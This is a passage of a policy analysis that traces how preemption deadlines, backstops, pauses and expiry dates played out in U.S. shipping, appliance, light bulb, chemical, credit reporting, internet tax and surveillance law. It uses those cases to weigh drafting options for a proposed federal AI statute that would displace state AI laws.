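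When a ship takes on ballast water in one port and releases it in another, it can carry invasive species between them. Ships also release kitchen water, shower water and many other liquids. Before 2018, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Coast Guard and individual states all regulated these discharges. The EPA's *Commercial Vessel Discharge Standards* describes this as a "patchwork" that Congress wanted to replace with a national system through the Vessel Incidental Discharge Act, which President Trump signed on December 4, 2018.

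Under the act, the EPA sets limits on discharges, and the Coast Guard then has two years to write rules for carrying out and enforcing them. Until both sets of rules are final, effective and enforceable, ships must keep following the EPA's 2013 permit. State and local requirements also continue to apply until then, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

Both agencies have been slow. The EPA's deadline was December 2020. It published a proposal that October and a supplement three years later, then signed the final rule on September 20, 2024, nearly four years late according to the National Law Review. EPA's *Vessel Incidental Discharge National Standards of Performance* (2024) applies mainly to commercial vessels at least 79 feet long. Garcia's *The Coast Guard's role in implementing the Vessel Incidental Discharge Act* (2024) describes three general standards and 20 for specific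 kinds of discharge.

The Coast Guard's deadline depends on when its two years began. The shipping news site MarineLink counted from when the EPA's rule took effect, which made the deadline November 8, 2026. In *US EPA's Vessel Incidental Discharge Act (VIDA)*, the ship certification company ABS counted from the rule's publication, which made it October 9. MarineLink reported in 2025 that the Coast Guard had not yet published a proposal. In June 2026 the agency was reviewing its existing ballast rule but had announced no changes, according to KURV's *Ship Water Rule May Prevent Damage To Port Communities*. It does not appear to have met either deadline.

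The delay has done less harm than it would have under most of the laws discussed so far, because federal and state protections both stayed in force under the vessel act. If Congress had displaced state law when the president signed the act, as the FRONTIER Act would, states would have lost their power over ship discharges eight years ago, and the new federal standards would still not apply.

A railroad rule displaces state law once the FRA has issued it, even if inspectors never check whether anyone complies. The vessel act displaces state law only once the federal system is enforceable, meaning that it can punish violations. An AI statute could apply the vessel act's test to the outside assessments of very large developers. Illinois could then enforce its audit law until the Under Secretary had written the licensing rules, licensed an assessor and gained the power to act on what the assessor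 found.

This arrangement has drawbacks too. The EPA wrote the 2013 permit to last five years, but ships are still following its requirements alongside whatever the states require. Shipping companies have waited eight years for the single national system that Congress promised.

The shipping companies' wait also casts some doubt on the argument that leaving state law in force will lead companies to push the agency to finish the federal rule. Shipping companies had that incentive, and the EPA was still nearly four years late. They may have shortened the delay, since the EPA had to deal with new ballast data from the Coast Guard and a change of administration. But it would be unwise to rely on industry pressure to make an agency meet a deadline.

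### When the covering rule gets old

The delays in the vessel and railroad cases show how well a coverage trigger protects the public until the first federal rule is issued. After that, neither statute returns power to the states if the rule becomes outdated.

Under the railroad clause, a court asks whether a federal rule covers the subject and does not consider the rule's age. A state that thinks a speed limit from 1971 is too high can ask the FRA to change it, and the FRA can refuse. The vessel act does require the EPA to review its standards at least every five years, and a governor with new information can petition for a review. But if the EPA keeps the old standard after review, the states must keep it too.

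A coverage trigger in the FRONTIER Act would leave models below the compute threshold to the states and keep state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting in force until federal rules replaced them. But if the Under Secretary set requirements for safety frameworks in mid-2027, federal rules would cover that subject from then on. If those requirements were still unchanged in 2031 and developers' methods had changed completely, the states would have no more power to respond than under a ban that took effect at signing.

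Congress could deal with this by limiting how long a rule counts as covering a subject, for example by having it stop displacing state law three years after the agency last updated it. It would be hard to decide what counts as an update. Basic signs were enough to cover a dangerous crossing in Tennessee, so a court might also accept an old rule that the agency had reissued with a new date and a few changed words. The statute would have to require a fresh finding that the rule still deals with the dangers of current models and let states challenge that finding in court.

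## Light bulb and chemical rules that return power to states when an agency is late

At least one federal law already limits how long an old standard can hold back the states. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which governs the energy and water use of household products, lets states set stricter rules for toilets, urinals, faucets and showerheads if the industry standard behind the federal limits goes five years without improvement. For light bulbs, the same act let California and Nevada move ahead of the rest of the country in case the Department of Energy fell behind. A 2016 law on toxic chemicals lets any state act once the EPA misses a deadline. Federal officials were late under all three provisions, so we can check whether power returned to the states and whether they used it.

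### The appliance bargain

In the early 1980s the Energy Department decided that most appliances needed no federal efficiency standard, a decision that would also have displaced state standards. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1985. By then several states were writing their own rules, so manufacturers negotiated a deal with environmental groups, accepting national standards in exchange for broad preemption. Congress enacted the deal in March 1987.

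A state generally may not set its own efficiency standard for a product that has a federal one. It can petition for an exemption, as the Department of Energy's *State Petitions for Exemption from Federal Preemption* explains, but it has to show unusual and compelling local needs. The department denied California's petition on washing machines in 2006 and Massachusetts's petition on gas furnaces in 2010. Massachusetts had sought a minimum furnace efficiency of 90 percent. The federal minimum for most gas furnaces was 78 percent from 1992 until 2015, when it rose to 80 percent.

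The act also forbids the department to weaken a standard. In 2002 the Bush administration tried to replace a strict new standard for air conditioners with a looser one, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the strict standard had become the minimum as soon as the department published it. Like the FRONTIER Act's rule for thresholds, this rule allows changes in only one direction, but it allows only stricter standards.

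A ban on weakening standards makes mistakes hard to correct, which would matter more for AI than for refrigerators. Engineers know fairly well how much electricity a better compressor saves, but nobody knows which safety tests will still be worth running in 2030, and a rule against dropping any of them could leave developers running useless tests. Such a ban would be safer applied to the law's coverage and reporting deadlines than to its technical methods.

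The ban also binds only the department, not Congress. In 2025 Congress repealed a new standard for tankless water heaters, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that had campaigned for the repeal. The older federal standard still applies, and so does the bar on state standards.

Periodic review has worked less well than the ban on weakening. In January 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the department had missed all 34 of the deadlines it examined, some by as much as 15 years. GAO estimated that the delays for just four types of product would cost at least $28 billion in lost energy savings by 2030. Two months before the report, the department had agreed to court-enforced deadlines to settle a lawsuit.

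In December 2007 Congress required the Department of Energy to re-examine every efficiency standard within six years and either propose a stricter one or publish a finding that the old one was adequate. By 2020 the department was behind again on about 25 types of product, and it took another lawsuit and settlement to make it act. For nearly all of these products, a missed deadline gave the states no new power, so manufacturers kept a single national standard however late the department was.

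### Nine years late in letting go of toilets

Water fixtures were an exception. In 1992 Congress limited new toilets to 1.6 gallons a flush and set similar limits for urinals, faucets and showerheads. It tied these limits to standards written by an industry body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. If that body went five years without tightening a standard to save water, the Energy Department had six months to publish a rule lifting preemption for any stricter state standard that applied to all sales of the product.

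The Department of Energy's *Energy Efficiency Program for Consumer Products* (2010) lifted preemption on December 22, 2010, about nine years late. According to the rule, the engineers last made a substantive change on water efficiency in April 1996 for toilets and urinals and in May 1996 for faucets and showerheads. The five years therefore ran out in the spring of 2001, and the department should have lifted preemption by that autumn.

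The decision was simple. The department skipped public comment because, it said, the law left it no choice once five years had passed, and the rule took effect the day it was published. *What does DOE water rule preemption waiver mean?*, an article in the plumbing trade publication Contractor, described the end of preemption as a "widely known secret for almost 10 years". Congress had written the clause to protect states from an inactive standard-setting body, but the clause depended on the department, which was also inactive.

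States used this power. California, Texas and Georgia had already passed laws limiting toilets to 1.28 gallons per flush before the department acted, and those requirements took full effect between 2012 and 2014. Their limit is a fifth lower than the federal one, which has not changed since Congress set it in 1992. Colorado adopted the same limit in 2014. California later limited showerheads to 1.8 gallons a minute, compared with the federal limit of 2.5.

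This is the best evidence that lapsing preemption, unlike the railroad and ship clauses, can work on a standard that has become outdated. It also shows that a drafter should change the approach for an AI law so that preemption ends on a date anyone can work out from public documents, with no announcement from the agency. If the Under Secretary had to declare the federal requirements outdated, states could wait years.

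The threat of stricter state rules did not lead the engineers to tighten their standard between 1996 and 2010. This is weak evidence about whether such a threat can work, because the department had not carried it out for most of that time.

The states' power over fixtures may not be secure. In May 2025 President Trump told the Energy Department to rescind its water limits or reduce them to the statutory minimum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds that the department must publish a notice "clarifying the scope" of preemption for showerheads, faucets, toilets and urinals. A notice cannot repeal the five-year clause, but it could give manufacturers an argument against the state laws. The Alliance for Water Efficiency's *AWE Submits Comments Opposing DOE Proposals to Rescind and Weaken Water Efficiency* (2025), which objects to the wider rollback, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory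 estimate that federal standards for all appliances cut Americans' utility bills by $105 billion in 2024.

### The light bulb backstop

Congress designed the light bulb provision more carefully, with a deadline, a fixed standard that would apply if the department missed it, and a role for two named states.

A traditional 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens of light, or 13 lumens per watt of electricity. In 2007 Congress required modest efficiency improvements from 2012, which halogen bulbs could meet, and told the Energy Department to consider stricter standards. The department had to start that work by January 2014 and, if it decided that stricter standards were justified, finish by January 2017. If it failed to complete the work as the statute required, or if its rule saved too little energy, it had to ban the sale of bulbs giving less than 45 lumens per watt from January 1, 2020. The Energy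 Department called this a "backstop" in a notice filed with California's regulators.

At 45 lumens per watt, a bulb as bright as an old 60-watt incandescent can use at most about 18 watts. Compact fluorescents and LEDs easily meet that standard, but ordinary incandescent and halogen bulbs fall far short of it.

California and Nevada could adopt the 45-lumen standard two years early, from January 2018, if the department had not issued its own rule. Manufacturers therefore faced at most one alternative to the national standard, and they knew in 2007 what it would be. In an AI law, Congress could likewise name the standard that states may enforce if the Under Secretary is late, which would answer much of the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

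The plan began to fail in December 2011, when House Republicans attached a rider to a spending bill forbidding the department to spend money on enforcing the existing limits on incandescent bulbs. Congress renewed the rider every year until 2017. The department decided that the rider also barred it from analyzing incandescent bulbs for the next standard, so when it proposed a rule in 2016 it could not do all the work the statute required. It therefore expected the backstop to apply, since the backstop was meant for cases where the agency could not do its job.

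In its last days, the Obama administration widened the law's definition of covered bulbs to include, starting in January 2020, reflector bulbs, candle-shaped chandelier bulbs and the globes over bathroom mirrors. The Trump administration withdrew that change in September 2019. That December, it decided that the standards for ordinary incandescent bulbs did not need to be stricter.

The department also concluded that the backstop had never come into force. It argued that the 2017 deadline applied only if it first decided that the standards should be stricter, and that it had missed no deadline because it had made no such decision. On that reading, an agency could avoid the penalty for inaction by never making the decision that triggers the deadline.

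The State of New York's *GSL Definition State Brief* lists fifteen states, including California and Nevada, that challenged the withdrawal in a federal appeals court. The court had not ruled when a new president took office.

California applied its own standard without waiting for the courts. It had required ordinary pear-shaped bulbs to produce at least 45 lumens per watt since January 2018, and in November 2019 the state's energy commission extended the requirement to most other shapes. The Energy Department claimed that the exception for California and Nevada no longer applied and that neither state could set any standard. Bulb manufacturers sued on similar grounds. On December 31, 2019, a federal judge refused to block the extended rule, and it took effect the next day. Nevada adopted the same standard by law in 2019.

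The Biden administration reversed the Department of Energy's position. In *Energy Conservation Program* (2022), a rule published that May, the department accepted that the backstop applied because it had failed to complete the work Congress required. A companion rule restored the wider definitions. The national standard took effect on July 25, 2022, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, an advocacy group, and the department phased in enforcement against retailers until August 2023.

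| Standard | Date it took effect | Compared with January 1, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 lumens per watt in California, pear-shaped bulbs | January 2018 | 2 years early |
| 45 lumens per watt in California, most other shapes | January 2020 | On time |
| 45 lumens per watt nationwide | July 2022 | 2 years and 7 months late |
| More than 120 lumens per watt nationwide | July 2028, as issued in 2024 | 8½ years later |

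The last row shows roughly how much time the backstop saved. The department issued the 120-lumen standard in April 2024 through the ordinary process, with a full economic analysis and several years' notice to manufacturers. Without a number already in the statute, the first strong national standard would probably have taken effect only around the end of that notice period. The backstop therefore brought it forward by about six years, even though a hostile administration had delayed it by more than two and a half. The delay did not affect Californians, who make up about an eighth of the country's population.

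The delay in the light bulb rules did less damage than its length suggests, because LEDs were getting cheaper and shoppers were switching to them anyway. The Department of Energy still estimated that its 2022 rules would save consumers nearly $3 billion a year.

The backstop was weak because Congress wrote that "the Secretary shall prohibit" the sale of inefficient bulbs, which made the ban depend on the official whose failure had triggered it. If Congress had made it illegal to sell the bulbs from January 2020, without requiring the department to act, the dispute over the missed deadline would have mattered much less. The FRONTIER Act's backstop for safety frameworks does not have this weakness.

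By 2022 ordinary LED bulbs gave about twice the light per watt that Congress had asked for in 2007, but the standard was still useful because it excluded the worst products. A compute figure written into an AI statute as a backstop would probably stop being useful much sooner. A duty such as paying for an outside assessment should stay useful longer.

The 2028 standard may not survive as issued. In 2025 the Energy Department was postponing seven Biden-era rules, and the EPA's summary of them included the one for general service lamps, the legal term for ordinary household bulbs. The ban on weakening should stop the department from lowering that standard, but Congress could still repeal it.

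### How the chemicals pause works

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals, but the agency banned very few of them. States restricted some of the others, and by 2016 manufacturers wanted a stronger federal program because it would reduce the number of different state laws. Congress amended the act that June, adding unusually detailed rules on the timing of preemption (15 U.S.C. § 2617).

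The EPA first designates a chemical as a high priority, which starts an evaluation of its risks. A few months later it publishes the scope of that evaluation, meaning the uses and hazards it will consider. From then on, no state may adopt a new restriction on those uses, which lawyers call "pause preemption". Existing state restrictions stay in force.

The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or when its deadline passes, whichever comes first. The deadline is three years after the evaluation begins, and the agency can extend it by up to six months. No one has to declare the agency late, which avoids the problem that delayed state action on toilets for nine years.

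If the EPA's evaluation finds that a use of the chemical presents no unreasonable risk, states may not restrict that use. The Federal Railroad Administration tried to claim the same effect for its decision not to regulate train crews. In the chemicals law, Congress expressly gave the EPA's finding this effect, and people can challenge the evaluation in court.

If the EPA finds that a chemical poses a risk, states are free to restrict it while the agency writes its own restrictions. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, a summary by the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, puts that period at two to three years. Once the federal rule takes effect, states cannot adopt new restrictions on the same uses and hazards, and in most cases they cannot keep enforcing ones they adopted after April 2016. They can still adopt a restriction identical to the federal one, and injured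 people can still sue under state law.

A state can also ask for a waiver during the pause. The EPA must grant it if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its restriction would not unduly burden interstate commerce or cause a violation of federal law. It must also grant one to a state that enacted or proposed its restriction early enough. The agency has 110 days to decide. Elsewhere in this field, a request that the agency ignores usually fails, but here the waiver takes effect automatically ten days after the missed deadline, and no one can challenge that approval in court.

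A similar waiver would be useful in an AI law. A state that found a danger the federal rules missed could submit a proposal, and the Under Secretary would have about four months to give reasons for rejecting it.

### Twenty lapsed pauses

The EPA designated its first 20 high-priority substances in December 2019, including formaldehyde, several solvents, flame retardants, and phthalates, which make plastic flexible. It missed the deadline for all 20, as Freedhoff, Karakitsos and colleagues (2025) explain in *TSCA Roundup*. The pause therefore expired for every one, and the states regained their power by the middle of 2023, counting the six-month extension.

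The agency was late on 22 evaluations, according to *EPA agrees to new deadlines for overdue chemical reviews* (Borst, 2024). Manufacturers had requested two of them, and the pause does not apply to evaluations that manufacturers request. It also did not apply to the first ten chemicals the agency studied after 2016, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*.

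About three years after the pauses ended, Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (May 2026) reported that few states had written comparable regulations for the chemicals affected by the delays. Washington comes closest to a counterexample. In 2023 it adopted a rule on toxic chemicals in consumer products. The proposed version, the Washington Department of Ecology's *WSR 22-24-107*, included restrictions on phthalates in vinyl flooring and on certain flame retardants in electronics. But the state filed the proposal in December 2022, before the last possible date for the pause to end, and was following a timetable from a 2019 state law, so it would probably have adopted the rule anyway.

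One likely reason for the inactivity is that a state restriction adopted during a lapse may not last. Studying a chemical, drafting a rule and defending it in court can take years, and the EPA's own restrictions would then override the rule. Washington planned for this with a section in its administrative code on what happens to the state's restrictions if a later EPA action preempts them. Other states may have decided that the work wasn't worth it.

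The lapse did not speed up the EPA either. Environmental groups sued, and the agency now has court-ordered deadlines running to the end of 2026. It finished six evaluations at the end of 2025, for five phthalates and a chemical used in tire rubber. As of June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), it still had ten to complete by December 31 and owed proposed restrictions on fourteen chemicals. Its authority to charge manufacturers fees for this work was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it.

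Michal Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 law and ran the EPA's chemicals office from 2021 to 2025, when the agency missed the deadline. She blames how the government has carried out and funded the law, not its preemption clause, according to Holland & Knight's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026), a summary from the law firm where she now works. Her explanation is partly a defense of her own record, but money clearly matters. A clause that returns power to the states doesn't give the agency money to hire toxicologists. Congress could give the Under Secretary strict deadlines under the FRONTIER Act and then fund an office too small to meet them.

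Congress may also change the federal test. The House draft published in January 2026 would require the EPA to reduce a chemical's unreasonable risk only as far as is "reasonably feasible", according to Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). Current law requires the agency to go as far as necessary to remove that risk. The environmental group EWG warns in *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026) that the draft would also let the EPA ignore some foreseeable ways in which people are exposed. Its example is firefighting foam made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. Ten states have banned the foam, and under the draft the EPA might override those bans by finding that it poses no unreasonable risk. EWG opposes the bill and chose a worrying example, but its legal reasoning is sound. If Congress weakens the federal test and leaves the preemption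 clause alone, federal protection will fall and states will be unable to make up the difference.

The chemicals law has no clause like the five-year one for toilets. Once an EPA restriction takes effect, it displaces state law for as long as it remains in force, even if the agency never reviews it again. The agency may also weaken it. The second Trump administration has been reconsidering the five restrictions that the Biden administration completed for the first group of chemicals, and plans to propose amended versions of two of them. If the amended restrictions are looser, states will still have to accept them unless the act preserves their older laws or the EPA grants them a waiver.

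States would probably respond faster to a lapse in federal preemption of AI laws than they did to the lapse for chemicals. California, New York and Illinois already have statutes on frontier models, and a state needs no laboratory to require a company to publish its safety tests. But a legislature would hesitate to pass a law that might be preempted as soon as the Under Secretary issued the late rule. Congress could reduce that hesitation by letting any state law adopted during a lapse stay in force for a fixed period, perhaps three years, after the federal rule arrives. This would also give companies a stronger reason to want the rule on time.

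## Expiry dates in credit reporting, internet tax and surveillance law

The chemical and light bulb laws gave power back to states when an agency missed a deadline. An expiry date puts the deadline on Congress, because the provision ends unless both chambers vote to renew it. The first expiry date on cigarette advertising rules made Congress return to the subject in 1969, but Congress then made the ban on state action broader and permanent. Congress has since put expiry dates on laws about credit reports, internet taxes and surveillance, which provide further evidence of how such dates work.

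### The 1996 credit reporting bargain

Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and payments and sell them to lenders, insurers and employers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates this trade, and at first it displaced only state laws that were inconsistent with it. By the early 1990s the Federal Trade Commission was getting more complaints about errors in credit reports than about anything else. In 1996 Congress amended the act to hold banks and other suppliers of this information responsible for its accuracy, and to limit how long bureaus could take to investigate disputed entries.

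Consumer Reports' *2003 Changes to the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes the 1996 law as an exchange with the industry in which consumers gained new rights and states temporarily lost the power to pass stronger protections in a few areas. These areas included the contents of credit reports, the duties of companies that supply information, and the sharing of customer data among companies with the same owner. Congress let California, Massachusetts and Vermont keep some of their existing stricter laws.

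The ban on state laws was set to end on January 1, 2004, while the federal duties had no expiry date. The Senate Banking Committee's *Amending Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003) explains that the national standards were experimental and that the drafters wanted to prompt Congress to review them once it could judge their effects on credit markets.

States would not have regained all their power on that date. Welborn (2003), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act: Preemption of State Law*, lists three conditions for a new state law to avoid preemption. The state had to enact it after January 1, 2004, declare that it was meant to supplement the federal act, and give consumers greater protection.

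The first condition created a problem for California. In 2003 its legislature passed a bill that would let bank customers stop some sharing of their data among affiliated companies, starting in July 2004. Welborn and Nott (2003) wrote in *Fair Credit Reporting Act: Frequently Asked Questions*, a report for Congress, that it was unclear whether the California law would take effect even if the federal ban expired, because the state would have enacted it too early. The June 2026 AI draft had a similar flaw. A better clause would let states pass laws during the preemption term that take effect the day it ends.

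### What the 2003 deadline produced

The deadline did prompt Congress to take up the issue. The House began hearings in May 2003, and the Senate Banking Committee held six between May 20 and July 31, with 29 witnesses from banks, credit bureaus, federal agencies, consumer groups and the Vermont attorney general's office. One of the six was the only hearing the committee had ever held on how affiliated companies share customer data.

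Yet the main question was nearly settled before most of the witnesses spoke. At the first House hearing, chairman Michael Oxley promised that his committee "will pass legislation reauthorizing" the act, according to the transcript in the House Financial Services Committee's *The Importance of the National Credit Reporting System* (2003). Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had already endorsed national standards. Insurance Journal's *Senate Addresses Consumer Interests in the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003) reported that Treasury secretary John Snow told senators in July that permanent renewal was a priority for the Bush administration.

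In March, the credit bureau TransUnion invited more than 20 congressional staff members to a symposium on what would happen if preemption ended, according to CU Times' *TransUnion says extension of FCRA federal exemption critical* (2003). The day before the first House hearing, the Financial Services Roundtable, a trade group, released a study claiming that failure to renew preemption could cost the economy nearly $90 billion in output and consumers $20 billion in extra interest.

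Bernie Sanders, then the senior minority member of the House subcommittee, replied that industry advertising was misleading, because the act itself was not expiring and the country had a national credit system before 1996. He also pointed out that Vermont and Massachusetts, which had kept stricter laws, had the two lowest consumer bankruptcy rates in the country, and that California had the lowest effective mortgage rates. Sanders admitted that Vermont's bankruptcy rate had a dozen other possible causes. His comparison makes the trade group's forecast hard to believe, because three states, including the largest in the country, had kept stricter rules for years and their residents could still get mortgages. It can't show that strict laws make credit cheaper.

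The House passed its bill in September 2003 and the Senate in early November. President Bush signed the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act on December 4, four weeks before the ban on state laws would have ended. This is a clear case of an expiry date making Congress act.

The U.S. Congress' *Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2003) benefited consumers in several ways. Anyone can get a free report every year from each national credit bureau. People who suspect identity theft can put a fraud alert on their file for at least 90 days, or for seven years if they file an identity theft report. Lenders who see an alert must take steps to check who is applying. Shops may print no more than the last five digits of a card number on an electronic receipt, and consumers can ask to see their credit scores.

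Some of this came from the states. Welborn and Nott wrote that Colorado, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Vermont already required one free report a year, and that Georgia required two. Congress let these states keep their laws but barred the others from requiring free reports more often than the federal law did.

The act also removed the expiry date and added preemption on several identity theft subjects, including fraud alerts and card receipts. FindLaw's *New Law Extends Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption* noted that several states, especially California, had passed or were passing limits on data sharing that would now be permanently preempted.

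Saunders, Mierzwinski and colleagues wrote in *Fixing the Credit Reporting System*, a memo from consumer groups, that the House bill took some useful steps but offered no meaningful solution to the most important problems raised at the hearings.

### Credit reporting without a deadline

According to the Senate Banking Committee, many witnesses in 2003 warned that the law would not keep up with the market without state activity. The committee agreed that consumer protections had to be able to evolve, and it relied on flexible federal guidelines and a series of studies for this.

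One study shows the weakness of that plan. The 2003 act required the Federal Trade Commission to examine the accuracy of credit reports, and the commission published its main results in 2013. Of about 1,000 people who checked their reports, one in five found an error that a bureau then corrected, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough to raise the price of a loan. Reducing errors had been the main purpose of the 1996 law, but Congress had given up its deadline ten years before the results came out, and it passed no major accuracy law in response.

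States could still act on subjects that the federal law did not list. One was the credit freeze, which stops a bureau from releasing a person's file to new lenders, to keep thieves from opening accounts in that person's name. Nearly every state passed a freeze law in the years after 2003. In 2018, after thieves stole the records of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, Congress made freezes free nationwide and preempted the state freeze laws.

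The Fair Credit Reporting Act still preempts state laws on the listed subjects. More than a dozen states have passed laws to keep medical debts off credit reports. In July 2025 a court struck down a federal rule that would have done the same nationwide. That October the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which interprets the act, took the position that it broadly overrides state laws on the contents of reports. If the courts agree, preemption that Congress adopted as a seven-year experiment will have blocked the states on this question nearly thirty years later.

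### The internet tax ban

Congress took a different approach to internet taxes. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities for three years from taxing internet access or imposing taxes that singled out online commerce. States that already taxed internet access could continue. The act imposed no requirements on internet companies, so only its ban on state and local taxes could expire.

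Congress renewed the internet tax ban for two years in 2001, let it lapse in November 2003, and restored it retroactively in December 2004 until 2007. It then renewed the ban for seven years. When that term ended in 2014, Congress extended the ban several times through spending bills, for a few weeks to about a year at a time. In February 2016 it made the ban permanent in a customs enforcement law. The states that had kept their old taxes had to end them by mid-2020.

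Some of these renewals did improve the law. The 1998 definition of internet access dated from the dial-up era and excluded telecommunications services, so several states concluded that they could tax part of a broadband connection. Congress had to reopen the act anyway, so it rewrote the definition in 2004 and again in 2007 to address this. An AI law would need the same sort of correction if its compute threshold stopped capturing the right models.

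The later renewals were much less useful. Extensions of a few weeks in a spending bill left no time to examine anything. They served mainly as leverage for senators who wanted a separate bill letting states collect sales tax from out-of-state online shops. Those senators dropped their resistance in 2016 in exchange for a promised vote on their bill. Congress never passed it, but the Supreme Court gave states that power in 2018.

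States do not seem to have rushed to tax internet access during the thirteen-month lapse. Like the states that held back when the chemicals pause ended, they had good reason to expect Congress to soon override anything they did, and for internet taxes Congress did so retroactively. An expiry date therefore gives states less power than it appears to if everyone expects Congress to renew preemption after it lapses.

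### Surveillance powers that lapsed

Expiry dates on surveillance laws limit federal agencies, not states. They are still useful evidence, because Congress has both renewed these provisions with little scrutiny and let them lapse.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, Congress made fourteen of them permanent and gave new expiry dates to the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. A third power, to watch a foreign suspect with no known link to a terrorist group, had a similar expiry date.

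In May 2011 Congress extended all three powers for four years without changing them, and President Obama signed the bill shortly before the deadline. When the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the agency had justified under the business records provision.

The deadline worked in much the same way both times, but the public knew more by 2015. Edward Snowden had revealed the phone records program in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute didn't authorize it. The expiry date meant that the government needed Congress's permission to continue the program. The renewal of an AI law with an expiry date would also depend on what Congress knew. If Congress had learned little about how developers and regulators behaved, the renewal would probably look more like the one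 in 2011. The FRONTIER Act's anonymized annual report wouldn't tell Congress much about any particular company.

The three powers lapsed in March 2020 and Congress has never restored them. Both chambers passed bills to renew them, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House never voted on the Senate's version. The FBI may still use the powers for investigations that began before the lapse.

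Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was due to expire in 2026. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the same database, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress passed the section in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years because some House Republicans would not accept five years.

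Attempts to renew Section 702 in 2026 failed in both chambers. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill extending the section to 2029, with criminal penalties for knowing violations of the search rules and a monthly review of every FBI search for an American's information. On June 5 the Senate refused to take up the bill, by 47 votes to 52, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, reports that the House then rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218. By that account, nineteen Republicans objected that the bill did not require warrants, while House Democrats objected to the president's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence.

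The section lapsed on June 12, with little effect. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that a special court approves the program once a year and that the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out. The court's approval runs to March 17, 2027. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program, but the new director, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection.

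This grace period protects the public from a sudden gap, but it also removes most of the pressure to meet the deadline. The same would happen if an AI law let its ban on state laws continue for a year after the expiry date while Congress finished its work. Companies would be shielded from state laws for another year, and Congress would treat the later date as the real deadline.

Since June, the dispute has been over which Congress should decide. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Jim Himes of Connecticut, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, supports the Section 702 program. *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that he urged Republicans to "get this thing done" before then and expects a "very different 702" otherwise. Advocacy groups including the ACLU want the next Congress to decide and have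 asked leaders to keep the renewal out of the annual defense bill, according to *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (Common Dreams). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that this was still unsettled as of November 18.

Drafters who set an expiry date are therefore also choosing who will negotiate the renewal. If the date falls in November or December of an election year, members who have just lost their seats may settle the matter in a hurry. If it falls in the autumn of an odd-numbered year, a new Congress has several months to hold hearings first, as it did in 2003.

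### How often expiry forces a decision

| Provision | First expiry date | What Congress did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state credit reporting laws | January 2004 | Made it permanent and wider, with new consumer rights | In force |
| Ban on internet access taxes | October 2001 | Renewed it repeatedly, revised it twice, made it permanent in 2016 | In force |
| Fourteen PATRIOT Act powers | December 2005 | Made them permanent in 2006 | In force |
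| Business records and roving wiretap powers | December 2005 | Renewed them several times, cut back the first in 2015 | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | December 2012 | Renewed it three times | Lapsed in June 2026; collection continues |

Both bans on state laws became permanent, as the ban on state cigarette advertising rules had before them. The provisions that lapsed were all federal powers with opponents on the left and the right. Three bans are too few to prove a rule, but the obvious explanation is that a well-organized industry supports a ban on state laws, while its opponents are spread among fifty state governments and consumer groups with other priorities.

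The broadest evidence on federal expiry dates comes from a different kind of provision, clauses that authorize spending on a program for a fixed number of years. In its annual count for fiscal 2024, the Congressional Budget Office found more than 1,200 that had already expired. Congress still provided roughly $500 billion that year for programs whose authorization had run out. It can fund a program without renewing its authorization, so missing the date has almost no consequences. The count shows that a date alone achieves little, but not how often Congress would ignore a date that had consequences.

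### Who gains bargaining power

The value of an expiry date to each side depends on what the law would be after that date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban on state laws saves an AI developer $40 million a year and its federal duties cost it $25 million a year. The table shows how much the developer would lose if Congress did nothing, which is also the most it should accept in new duties in exchange for a renewal.

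| What expires | What happens if Congress does nothing | The developer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on state laws | Federal duties continue and states can add their own | $40 million a year |
| The ban and the federal duties | The federal duties end and states can write their own | $15 million a year |
| Neither | Nothing changes | Nothing |

When only the ban on state laws expires, safety advocates can wait, and the industry has to offer Congress something to get the ban renewed. The credit industry was in this position in 2003, and its concessions included free credit reports and fraud alerts.

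If everything expires together, advocates have a lot to lose too, because residents of states without an AI law would have no protection. The developer might even prefer expiry. If only a few states had passed laws, and the ban saved the developer $20 million a year while the federal rules cost it $25 million, expiry would leave it $5 million a year better off. Under the June 2026 draft, everything except the whistleblower protections would expire together.

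The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so advocates who want stronger rules would need a new statute, while the industry could keep the existing rules without one.

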